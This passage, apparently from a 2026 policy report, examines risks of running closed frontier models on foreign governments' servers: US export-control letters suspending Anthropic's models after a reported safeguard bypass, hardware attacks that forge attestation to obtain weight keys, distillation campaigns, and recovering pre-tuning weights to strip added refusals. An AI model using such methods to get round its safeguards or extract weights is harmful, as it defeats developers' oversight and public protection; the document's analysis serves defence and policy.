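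The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send one without first publishing a general rule. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the order was prompted by a report in which Amazon researchers described a way round Fable's safeguards. Public reports said the method unlocked the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its faults, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right.

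*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the legal basis for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown doubts that either provision authorises the controls. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let BIS control remote use. A concern about Russian and Chinese spies also does not obviously justify requiring a licence for every foreigner.

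A customer with employees in Canada sued on some of these grounds. The objections look strong, but they did not keep the models running, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same day. A developer that disagrees with such a letter will usually comply before contesting it.

On 26 June a second letter let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed offline until the department ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

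*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that foreign customers began to regain access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American institutions. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, add that the order initially made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

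### The November 2026 rule

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), the new rule removed the country tiers, class 4E091, the claim over foreign-made weights and the licence exception with its security conditions. The new rule regulates advanced chips and the people who use them remotely, but adds no new control on weights.

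An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre gives certain companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, less than 1% of what the first phase of Stargate UAE could hold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as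 a small order, without a licence.

The obligation continues after the chips arrive. If a foreign data centre later starts selling that much computing to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Exporters must also find out who owns a data centre's customers, and if the centre can't or won't tell them, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. This is easy when a ministry is the only user of its rack, but awkward for a sovereign cloud that has promised not to share its customers' affairs with the US government, because its chip supplier must now be able to show BIS how the cloud checks those customers.

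The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions solely among certain preapproved entities. WilmerHale and the National Law Review mention only the other five countries, but both wrote before the rule took effect. If Holland & Knight is right, a shipment to Stargate UAE needs a licence unless G42 and every other party to the shipment are on the approved list.

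The rule may still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for all of it, since Congress never passed the bill on remote access.

### What a developer needs today

No classification in the US export rules now specifically covers model weights. A developer that ships closed weights to a friendly government probably needs no licence for the weights, although general bans on embargoed countries and certain military users still apply. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that abandoning the Diffusion Rule left the underlying law intact. The Commerce Department used that law to issue a letter in June, and it could send a similar one to any developer.

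The table compares the rules for three recipients of a closed model above the old threshold. The control on serving Chinese companies applies to all three.

| Recipient | Weights, had BIS enforced the Diffusion Rule | Weights now | Advanced chips now |
|---|---|---|---|
| German operator, such as SAP's Delos | No licence if the site met the security conditions | No standing licence rule; a letter could impose one | No new country-based licence |
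| Singapore government agency | Licence, which BIS would probably refuse | Same as for Germany | Licence |
| Emirati company, such as G42 | Licence, which BIS would probably refuse | Same as for Germany | Licence, unless every party has approval |

Developers now have more freedom to place weights abroad but less certainty that they can keep them there. Under the Diffusion Rule, Google could have looked up that a German site was acceptable and what security measures it needed. Today it can send a model to Thailand without meeting any published American standard for protecting the weights, but BIS could send it a letter restricting such exports the following week. BIS can attach security conditions to a chip licence, which might protect the weights indirectly, but only where the chips need a licence.

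Much of the control has therefore become informal. On the day of the second Anthropic letter, another developer released new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, after telling officials who the partners were. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. A foreign ministry that wants to run such a model on its own servers should expect the US government to have a say, even though no published rule requires it.

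### Whether a local copy would have kept running

Governments that buy local copies want protection from this kind of order. The consultancy Thoughtworks argues that a British institution would not be exposed to American export controls if it ran Lumen Sovereign, a model that a British coalition plans to train in Britain, in an air-gapped British data centre. That is reasonable for a British model, but an American model on the same servers would still be an American item under export law, so its protection would come mainly from being disconnected from outside networks.

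Local hardware alone would not have kept Fable available to foreigners in June. If Anthropic had served Fable from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, as OpenAI does with its models, it would still have been giving foreigners access and would have had to stop. A model on Google's connected servers would also have stopped working once the heartbeat ended.

An air-gapped copy would almost certainly have kept running. The June letter bound Anthropic, but the litigation over the Pentagon's copies established that Anthropic can't log in to a disconnected system to switch Claude off. Commerce could have sent a similar letter to the system's operator. A local operator with business in the United States, such as T-Systems, might well have obeyed it. A ministry that ran the system with its own staff could have ignored it, but would have risked losing access to future chips and models.

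The developer would still have had to stop sending updates, because each new version is a fresh export and the letter required a licence for any export of the two models. A new decryption key would probably have needed a licence too, because US export rules treat handing over a key much like handing over the software it unlocks if the sender knows what the key will do. An air-gapped rack that needed periodic new keys from the developer would therefore have depended on US approval, but only when a key was due.

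The order's effect on a rack would have depended on how often the rack needed a new key. A rack that needed one every 7 days would have stopped within a week of 12 June and stayed off until the order ended. With a 90-day interval, a rack would have had only about a one-in-five chance of needing a new key during the 18 days. A rack that never needed a new key would have been unaffected.

### Why the customer's independence prevents a recall

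Even if the government had been right that the Fable bypass gave any user the skills of a competent hacker, Anthropic could have protected the public because it ran every copy of the model itself. It removed the model the same evening and brought it back with tighter safeguards. On a disconnected server rack, the flawed version would have kept working until someone installed a replacement. If the host state's intelligence service had found the unrestricted model useful, it might have preferred not to install the replacement.

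Fable's ordinary safeguards also relied on contact with the developer. Anthropic didn't claim that the model could resist every attempt to bypass its rules, so it planned to detect successful attempts quickly and shut them down, and it kept customer data for 30 days for that purpose. It could have done none of this on a disconnected rack. A developer that relies on such safeguards to justify releasing a model has good reason not to sell it for air-gapped use, even to a buyer it trusts.

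An expiring key only partly resolves the conflict between letting the developer recall a dangerous model and protecting the customer from a US cutoff. A 90-day key would probably have kept a ministry's model running through the June order, but it would also have let a dangerous model run for up to 90 days after a recall, or 45 on average. Any change that shortens this delay also lets Washington cut off the customer sooner. Giving the key to a third party only changes who decides, and the host state or the United States could still pressure that party.

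It would be easier for a developer to put older or less capable models on disconnected racks, where a recall would matter less, and keep its strongest models on machines it can access remotely. Google's choice of the smaller Flash models and OpenAI's delay in bringing new models to the UAE are consistent with this approach, though neither company has given it as the reason.

Customers could instead negotiate guarantees of access, which Woodward and Rogoyski recommend as one part of a wider strategy. They also explain why governments may not rely on such guarantees. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterward it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The June order gives governments a similar reason to doubt any promise about AI, since customers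 lost access to Fable without warning and usually had no remedy under their contracts.

Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest open-weight models as a hedge, since nobody can recall them. These models are less capable than the best closed ones, although the gap is shrinking. In July 2026, British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, succeeded six or seven times in ten.

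## Attacks on encrypted computing by someone who holds the machine

A developer whose model runs on a foreign government's servers can sue, withhold updates or ask Washington to intervene after a theft, but to prevent one it relies mainly on the memory encryption used in confidential computing. In 2025, university researchers broke the versions that Intel and AMD build into their server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacks required physical access to the server, which a host state can always get.

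### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a developer installs a closed model at a foreign ministry, storing the encrypted weights on the rack's disks and the key on its own server. When a technician starts the machine, its Intel or AMD processor sets up a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that virtual machine's memory with a temporary key. The processor then signs an attestation containing fingerprints of the loaded software, and a chain of certificates links the signature to the manufacturer.

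The GPU that will run the model produces an attestation too. NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU at the factory, and the chip signs its report with another key derived from that one. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the checks that follow. Software in the confidential virtual machine confirms that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA and uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares 64 measurements of the chip's firmware and settings with reference values from another NVIDIA service.

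A verification service checks the processor's report and the GPU's report together. If both pass, the developer can send the model's decryption key into the confidential virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. This usually happens once, at startup. Without something like the heartbeat on Google's connected servers, the developer has no further control until the machine restarts.

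The virtual machine uses the key to decrypt the weights in its protected memory. The GPU cannot read that memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts them in ordinary memory. The GPU copies them, decrypts them and stores them in a part of its own memory that the rest of the server cannot read. Prompts and answers travel the same way.

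The protection reduces speed only slightly. When NVIDIA tested an open-weight model on Blackwell chips, output fell by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the load. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, already uses this system with the computer maker Dell to protect its weights on customers' premises, according to NVIDIA. Speed is therefore a poor reason for a developer to leave the feature off, and how much it protects matters more.

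### Where the weights are still readable

A GPU can calculate only with unencrypted weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for making weights in GPU memory harder to steal, explains that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips restrict who may read that memory but don't encrypt it. The chip reads the weights for every word it produces, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much.

Other papers give a different impression. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts its memory, but that no cloud company offered it with confidential computing at the time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as "protected the entire time", including in GPU memory, which is true if access control counts as protection. *CloakLM* is probably right about the encryption, since it is more recent than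 the B100 claim and addresses the question directly.

The table shows what NVIDIA's last three generations cover.

| Part of the server | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor's memory | Encryption by the Intel or AMD processor | Same | NVIDIA claims protection with its own Vera processors |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encryption | Encryption | Encryption |
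| GPU memory | Plain weights behind access controls | Plain weights behind access controls, according to *CloakLM* | NVIDIA claims protection without saying whether it means encryption |
| Links between GPUs | No encryption | Encryption across up to 8 GPUs | Encryption across 72 GPUs |

VentureBeat describes the Rubin system as the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. Google's connected server for Gemini has eight H200s from the earlier Hopper generation, so the links between them are probably unencrypted. Those links mostly carry intermediate results, while each chip keeps its own share of the weights, so someone tapping the links would learn more about the ministry's prompts than about Gemini.

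Chips from other makers need their own protection. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing when she wrote, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. A developer that uses several kinds of chip would have to choose carefully which ones it sends abroad.

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tested an NVIDIA H100 GPU from the position of a hostile server owner. They tried to read about four million locations in its control registers, which hold the GPU's settings. With protection off, nearly 8% returned a value. With protection on, only 1,042 did, but NVIDIA has not documented what those are for. The researchers also found that some information about commands travelled unencrypted, so the owner could follow the sequence of operations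 and perhaps disturb it.

Gu and colleagues did not find a way to read the weights, but they rated the security of the path the weights travel as unknown because it runs through NVIDIA software whose code is secret. They inferred that this software encrypts the weights in the way described above. A developer under contract with NVIDIA may know more, but outsiders can't check this path, which matters most for theft.

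### Three attacks on the processor's memory

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory of the main processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to the same weakness, which the third, WireTap, also exploited. The weakness is that a server processor always produces the same result when it encrypts the same data at the same address. Someone watching the encrypted traffic can't read it directly, but can spot repetitions and use them to work out secrets that have few possible values.

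Intel's earlier chips for personal computers encrypted the same data differently on every write. Intel dropped this in its server chips so they could protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Each team reached the memory traffic through an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

**WireTap.** Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University attacked Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which use older DDR4 memory. They built the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. The key belonged to SGX, an Intel technology that protects individual programs. Anyone who has it can falsely attest that an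 unprotected program is protected. WireTap did not break GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's system relies on protected virtual machines instead of SGX programs.

**Battering RAM** uses an interposer that a team from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham in Britain built for less than €50. KU Leuven says it works on both Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory. The device both watches and interferes with memory traffic. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. On Intel's chips, the team could read and change SGX-protected memory at will. KU Leuven reported no test on a GPU system. The university says that the attack leaves no trace, and that an attacker might reach the motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance.

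Most of the WireTap team then extended its work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors with a setup that cost less than $1,000, which earlier research had priced at about $170,000. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), which the operator of a rack already has. Schneier's blog puts the time needed at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives about 15.

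Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that gives an Intel machine's attestations their authority, which let them sign a false report about any machine. According to the forum post, one of their forgeries contained nonsensical measurements but still passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on the AMD chip. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from hostile software, but it does not hide the traffic from a device attached to the memory.

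TEE.fail also undermined GPU attestation without breaking into an NVIDIA chip. The team presented a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own and passed the check while running the work with no protection. This succeeded because software in the confidential virtual machine normally checks the GPU. Once an attacker can forge the proof that this software is genuine, the GPU's report proves only that a real GPU exists somewhere. The team demonstrated the attack on two applications built with Phala Network's dstack toolkit, including a front end for a language model.

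### The chipmakers' replies and the partial fixes

Intel replied that such physical attacks were outside what it had promised to prevent. It wrote that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and that it would not register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its position on the earlier attacks and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix, also because physical attacks are outside what it promised to prevent.

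The chipmakers' position has some merit, since they designed the technology for data centres where someone trustworthy controls physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, argues that the attacks only confirm that physical attacks belong outside its protection. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use the technology to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. A developer that relies on it to protect weights in a foreign ministry is using it for the same purpose, although the chipmakers have stated in writing that it does not protect against physical attacks.

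NVIDIA's design, by contrast, assumes that an attacker may have physical access to the server and may tap the link to the GPU, according to Gu and colleagues. It excludes only more difficult physical attacks, such as opening the chip package. But the design requires a secure Intel or AMD processor beside the GPU, so the whole system is no more resistant to attack than that processor.

The available fixes are partial. After the 2024 BadRAM attack, AMD added a startup check for addresses that lead to the same place in memory, and attestation now reports whether the check ran. Battering RAM, a later attack, worked despite these changes. Intel recommends a further integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, but it doesn't remove the repetition that TEE.fail exploits. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot update the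 memory encryption on existing chips, so a full fix requires new hardware.

Other defences rely on knowing where a machine is or who controls it. Intel suggests that owners identify the machines they control, so that customers can judge the physical security. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines in a similar way, and some blockchain companies are adding checks that a processor is inside a known cloud data centre. These measures would stop a hobbyist running a server at home, but they don't help a developer who suspects the government that controls the data centre.

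### What a host state could do with these results

A host state easily meets the conditions of the 2025 attacks. At a Tier 3 site its own staff may already run the operating system, and the cost is trivial. If the developer's key server accepted a forged attestation, it would send the decryption key to a machine that protected nothing. The state already has the encrypted weights on its disks, so it could decrypt them without attacking the GPU.

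No one has published such a theft, but researchers have passed the GPU check without any protection in place, which is the most important step. A developer should therefore assume that a capable host state can defeat attestation on these Intel and AMD processors. This affects Google's connected product because it relies on Intel's attestation to protect Gemini's weights, although Google may have added safeguards it has not described.

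A developer that stays connected to the deployment can make the attack harder. It can register individual processors and release decryption keys only to those, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. A signing key stolen from any other machine would then be useless, although the state could try to extract the key from a registered processor in its own building. The developer would also see every request for a decryption key, and an unexpected one might expose the attempt.

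An air-gapped site lacks these protections. If a module on the rack did the checking, the developer would not see what it approved. Someone would have to bring in NVIDIA's list of revoked certificates by hand, so the rack could go on accepting a leaked key for weeks after NVIDIA or Intel revoked it.

Reading the weights directly from the processor's memory would take far more work than stealing a key. The TEE.fail setup monitored one memory channel, and such a server has at least 16. The method also works best on data with few possible values, and a block of model weights has too many to list. Less direct routes may exist. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by analysing encrypted memory, but the entry does not indicate that the attack worked on frontier-size models.

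Taking the weights from the GPU would be harder still. Its memory is inside the same package as the processor core, under protective layers, and Gu and colleagues say that anyone who opened the package would probably destroy the chip. A state with a good laboratory and a large supply of chips could keep trying after some failures. But on a server like Google's, it would have to succeed with several chips, because each of the eight probably holds only part of the model.

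No one has publicly demonstrated stealing a full frontier model from a protected GPU system, extracting the secret key inside an NVIDIA GPU, or reading unencrypted weights from the memory of a running, protected GPU. TEE.fail tested Intel and AMD processors, so its results don't settle how well NVIDIA's Vera processors would hold up. The lack of public demonstrations is only slightly reassuring, because university teams have no frontier weights to steal and an intelligence service that succeeded would keep it secret.

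The same weakness affects customers when someone else holds the machine. At a Tier 1 site, an American cloud provider under a court order could in principle exploit it to read a ministry's prompts, despite the attestation Microsoft is adding to its sovereign cloud. An Ethiopian ministry whose prompts went to Abu Dhabi would have even less protection. If OpenAI offered attestation, the ministry would still have to trust whoever controlled the building not to forge the report.

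### Stronger boxes, guards and weight modules

One proposed defense is an enclosure that surrounds the hardware with sensors and erases the keys inside if someone drills into it, opens it or cools it abnormally. Small modules of this kind have protected banks' keys for decades. A model server is much harder to enclose, because the case would have to cover the processor, its memory and the GPUs while letting power and data through and several kilowatts of heat out. Technicians also have to open servers to replace failed parts. NVIDIA advertises encryption and attestation for its AI servers, but not an enclosure that erases keys.

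The developer could also post its own guards. This needs no new technology, and *TEE Anchor* acknowledges that well-guarded data centres are much safer from interposers. NVIDIA now sells a version of its system, Confidential Bare Metal, that lets the AI company run and verify dedicated machines itself without having to trust the infrastructure provider. Guards would be a useful addition because they could watch for anyone opening a server. They could not stop the host state's police, but the state would have to act openly and so risk losing future models. A ministry that bought an air-gapped rack for independence would probably refuse them.

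The most ambitious proposal is a "tamper-proof secure weight module", specialised hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranked it eighth in importance among the things the field should work on, and ranked wider use of confidential computing fourth. The ranking drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. Sella Nevo, one of the paper's senior authors, led the RAND study behind the security levels.

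Gekker and colleagues call for a push to "design and build" such modules, so evidently no finished product existed in July 2026. Nothing public suggests that one has reached a foreign site since. Confidential computing is sold and used despite the weaknesses described above.

To withstand a host state, a module would have to keep the decryption key and the decrypted weights inside a sealed device at all times. The GPU would have to be inside too, because it reads the weights constantly. Sending the key straight to the GPU, bypassing the processor's memory, would remove the target of the 2025 attacks, but an attacker who controlled the software could still use the GPU to copy the weights out. The module would therefore also have to block such copying or limit outgoing traffic, which a later section discusses.

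Such a module would also create a risk for the customer. If a power fault or a clumsy repair looked like tampering, the module would erase its keys and the ministry's model would stop. Only the developer could restore the keys, perhaps after getting a US export licence. A ministry might reasonably ask for a module that is slower to erase its keys, but this would give a thief more time.

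## What logs, outputs and fine-tuned copies reveal

Even a perfect weight module would protect only the original weights. The site would still hold users' questions, the model's answers and perhaps fine-tuned copies, and the host state could learn a great deal from them. Some of what it learned would harm the developer, but the customer often has more to lose.

### What officials' questions give away

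A single log entry at the justice ministry concerns one official and one case, but a few months of entries could show which politicians the prosecutors were investigating. They could also show what the prosecutors had not yet proved, because people ask about what they don't know. Much of this information would not appear in the finished files.

The host state's intelligence service might get access to these logs even if it has no right to see prosecutors' files. An operator who sends a log to the vendor to diagnose a fault also sends the prompts in it, unless someone removes them first. At a regional hub, such as the one planned in Abu Dhabi, the host state might also be able to read questions from officials in other countries.

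### Answers as training material

The model's answers are valuable to anyone who wants to build a rival through distillation. To do this, a company collects many prompts, records the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to write similar ones. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are the most useful, because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but object when competitors do it.

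In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of such copying, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced reasoning text in bulk.

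Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Each prompt looked harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from accounts that acted together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses and request metadata, with some help from other firms that had seen the same users. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

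The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with all three developers and supports the chip export controls that it says the episode justifies. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation within a long dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. But even readers who doubt Anthropic's view of the three companies can learn from its account how a developer detects copying.

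Almost none of those methods would work on a server that the host state operates. The ministry would not need false accounts, because its staff are entitled to use the model. The host state would also set any limit on requests and keep the records. If the server were air-gapped, nobody at the developer would notice one department asking for 50,000 worked solutions overnight. OpenAI's service in the UAE is safer in this respect because OpenAI runs it and can see how much each account uses.

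The main remaining limit on copying is the speed of the hardware, and it is a weak one. If an eight-chip server like Google's wrote 4,000 tokens a second in total and each answer was 1,000 tokens long, it would match the DeepSeek campaign in about ten hours and all three campaigns in 46 days. If officials needed the server during the day and the copying ran for only ten hours each night, matching all three would take just under four months. The resulting text would take up roughly 65 gigabytes and fit on a USB stick. A contract can forbid the copying, but the developer would have to trust the customer to obey, as Anthropic did with its two restrictions at the Pentagon.

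### How much capability distillation transfers

A distilled copy is usually much weaker than the original. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning text from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, depending on which model supplied the text. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to about 3%.

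The results were much weaker on MATH, a harder set of problems, where reasoning text brought the small model to 12–16%, compared with 11% for questions and answers alone. The large gain on GSM8K may also be partly misleading, because a starting score below 1% suggests that the model was failing to present its answers in the expected format, and learning a format is easier than learning mathematics.

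The small model learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, though the summaries still helped. A developer can therefore protect itself somewhat by showing users only a summary. At a foreign site, this protection depends on the full reasoning staying inside the encrypted part of the server, because the operator could record it outside.

Other experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the stronger model, called the teacher. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained very small models to write summaries. The one taught by a reasoning model scored about 19 points higher than the untrained version, but the one taught by an ordinary model as large as the reasoning model showed no significant gain. *ActionOPD* (2026) describes small models trained to copy stronger models' decisions in tasks with many steps. Their average scores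 on tests not used in training rose by only 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points.

A host state may be able to use a frontier model's outputs to improve a weaker model without training it. *D-Skill* (2026) compared how GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna handled the same tasks, and turned the differences into written instructions for Luna. In its tests, the instructions worked as well as methods that change a model's weights. A ministry could keep such instructions after the developer withdraws the stronger model and use them with an open-weight model, though the benefit might be smaller.

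*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) states that anyone with access to a frontier model's answers can replicate "a substantial fraction" of its capability for much less than the original cost. The experiments above support this better for narrow skills than for general ability. Anthropic didn't publish how much Claude's answers had improved its rivals' models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still did far worse than the best closed models in the simulated network attack that government testers ran in July 2026, but outsiders don't know how much of K3's capability came from distillation.

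Copying the weights would give a host state the whole model at once, whereas distillation requires a reasonably good starting model, chips for training and well-chosen prompts. Distillation would be most useful to a state with a domestic AI company that wanted to catch up in one area, such as coding.

### How an adapter changes a model

Fine-tuned copies can expose far more of the original than answers do. Engineers store a model's weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A. Multiplying them gives the change, so the tuned matrix is

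W' = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which contains 16 million numbers. If B is 4,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,000, together they contain 128,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many, but their product has the same shape as W. The adapter's rank is 16, which is the number of independent patterns of change it can make. At two bytes per number, W takes up 32 megabytes and the adapter 256 kilobytes.

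The reduction in size is similar for a whole model. A researcher's adapter for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b has about 60 million parameters, compared with the model's 21 billion, according to the model card *gpt-oss-20b-base*. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up about 120 megabytes and the model 42 gigabytes.

A host state that has only the adapter can't run the model. But if the operator adds BA to W and saves the result, the merged copy is a complete model, nearly identical to the original. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) found in a vision model that the change from tuning was tiny compared with the weights.

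That paper also describes an attack on defences that scramble a tuned model's weights with a secret transformation. The attack undid the scrambling by lining the weights up with those of the public model it was tuned from. It would not work directly on a closed model, whose original weights are not public, but it suggests that scrambling is a poor substitute for keeping the weights encrypted.

A developer might want to fine-tune a model on a ministry's data without showing the ministry the model, while the ministry keeps its data hidden from the developer. Cryptographers have designed protocols for this, but *VeilTune* (2026) reports that three of them revealed intermediate results during training. The data's owner could use these results to train an imitation of the adapter, the set of weights added by fine-tuning. The underlying model, which is the developer's main asset, stayed hidden.

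### Recovering the original from tuned copies

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that someone who holds several merged copies of the same original model can work out its weights almost exactly. One copy isn't enough to tell which part of each number came from the original weights, W, and which from the fine-tuning update, BA. But W is the same in every copy, so someone with several copies can separate the two.

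The Spectral DeTuning method starts with the average of the copies as a rough guess at W. It subtracts this guess from each copy and takes the strongest patterns in what remains, up to the rank of the adapter, as an estimate of that copy's BA. Subtracting each estimate from its copy and averaging the results gives a better guess at W, and the process repeats until the guess settles. The attacker doesn't need to have the tuning data or run the model. On a cluster of desktop graphics cards, the method could recover Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model with about seven billion weights, in under five minutes.

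The table gives the team's main results. Errors are on a logarithmic scale, so a drop of 2 means the typical difference from the original weights is ten times smaller.

| Model | Merged copies used | Error of an ordinary tuned copy | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, an image classifier | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
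| Mistral-7B, after tuning on example answers | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, after further tuning on human preferences | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

For Mistral-7B fine-tuned on example answers, recovery made the typical error about 8,000 times smaller. The recovered models also behaved like the originals. The method worked on copies of Stable Diffusion from a public marketplace, whose adapters the team had not made for the purpose. It also worked on adapters of different ranks, though with somewhat larger errors.

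The attack has only been shown on copies tuned with LoRA, and Horwitz and colleagues thought recovery after full fine-tuning was probably the hardest case. Mistral-7B is far smaller than a frontier model, but the method handles each matrix separately, so a larger model would mainly need more computing. The team knew of no defence and expected later methods to need fewer copies.

Two years later, *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) still treated Spectral DeTuning as the state of the art in recovering weights. It proposed a defence that strips the strongest patterns from the original weights before delivery and puts them in the adapters, which work only with keys held in secure hardware. Without the keys, Stable Diffusion produced broken images and Llama 3 produced nonsense, but both worked normally with them. Spectral DeTuning could no longer recover Stable Diffusion's original weights.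 Retraining the damaged image model on 100,000 examples restored much of its score on one measure, though the team considers the result far below the original. The paper offers no formal guarantee and excludes physical attacks and stolen keys, the methods best suited to a host state.

A host state that holds one merged copy gains little from recovering the exact original, since it can run and further tune the copy it has. Recovery matters more if the tuning did something the state wants to undo. Suppose a developer gave eight ministries merged copies of a closed model, each with an adapter that made it refuse more requests. The state could use the copies together to recover the version without those extra refusals. It could also subtract the recovered original from each copy to isolate each ministry's adapter, then look for traces of the files the ministry had used.

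So far, though, neither Google's racks nor OpenAI's service in the UAE seems to let customers fine-tune the closed models there.

Someone who wants the behaviour of an untuned model, rather than its exact weights, may need only one fine-tuned copy. VentureBeat reports that the maker of the gpt-oss-20b adapter applied it to three of the model's layers. The model then stopped reasoning through problems and went back to continuing whatever text it received.

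### Extracting the tuning data

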